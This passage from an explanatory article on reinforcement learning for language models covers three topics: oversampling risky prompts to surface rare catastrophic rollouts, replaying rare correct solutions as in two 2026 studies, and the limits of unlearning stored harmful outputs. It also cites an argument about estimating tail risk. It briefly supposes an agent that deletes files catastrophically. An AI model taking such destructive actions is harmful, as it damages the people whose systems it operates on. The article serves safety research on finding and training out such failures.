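If certain prompts are known to be risky, using larger groups for those prompts can find more catastrophes with modest extra sampling. Suppose 125 of 12,500 prompts lead to a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and the others never do. Sampling eight rollouts per prompt takes 100,000 rollouts and finds one catastrophe on average. Raising the group size to 128 on the risky prompts alone adds 15% to the sampling and finds 16 on average. If the update averages over rollouts instead of groups, each rollout from a large group needs a weight of 1/16 to keep its prompt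 from counting 16 times as much as the others.

### Replaying rare correct solutions

Training can also store a rare output and reuse it. Two studies from 2026 did this with correct solutions that reinforcement learning tends to lose. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports a simulation in which a policy started with two equally good kinds of answer. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within 200 updates.

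d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first example of each distinct correct solution. Alongside the ordinary update, a separate loss raises the probability of every stored solution to a prompt equally, however often the model found it. The stored answers never enter the group's rewards, so they don't affect its mean or standard deviation. With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO, and its correct answers showed 1.9 times as much variety.

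Li, Galhotra and Cardie sampled 128 answers per problem before training and kept up to three different correct ones. Their method replays an answer only when the model has become less likely to produce it than it was before training. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 41.2% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 37.9% when trained with GRPO. A half-billion-parameter model hardly improved on that measure, but the share of problems it solved within eight attempts rose from 45.4% to 46.9%.

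They also tested adding the stored answers directly to the GRPO group. First-attempt accuracy rose to 39.7% for the larger model but fell from 24.8% to 21.9% for the smaller one, so this approach was less reliable than a separate loss.

### Why replaying harm is different

Neither study replayed harmful outputs. A stored correct solution can only be reinforced up to a probability of 1, but a loss that lowers the probability π of a stored catastrophic output has no such limit, because log π can fall indefinitely. In a model with one logit per answer, the gradient of log π with respect to the answer's own logit is 1 − π, which is nearly 1 for a rare answer. Each replay therefore produces a nearly full-size update however rare the answer has become, and keeps changing the model long after the danger has passed.

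Steps of fixed size are attractive because they would make the stored answer's probability fall exponentially instead of like 1/t. A developer could stop the replay once the probability dropped below a chosen level, or multiply each step by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when sampled. Multiplying by this ratio corrects for the age of the sample, but it slows the decline to 1/t again.

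A stored harmful example also covers less of the problem than a stored correct one. One correct solution is enough to solve a task, but an agent that unlearns one way of deleting files may still know many others. Adding the catastrophe to every GRPO group of eight would give it an advantage of about −2.65 each time and raise its frequency from one rollout in a thousand to one in eight. Correcting for this higher frequency requires an estimate of the true rate.

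### Failures nobody thought to provoke

Oversampling needs a hazard that someone can stage, replay needs an output that sampling has already found, and the estimation methods need a judge that recognises the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the input space may be too large to search for every potential catastrophe, so training against the bad inputs that are found cannot give confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically. It proposes research into estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one.

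A developer might stage ten known hazards thousands of times each and still miss an eleventh that occurs once in a million rollouts. A training run of a million ordinary rollouts would have a 37% chance of never sampling it, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand cases.
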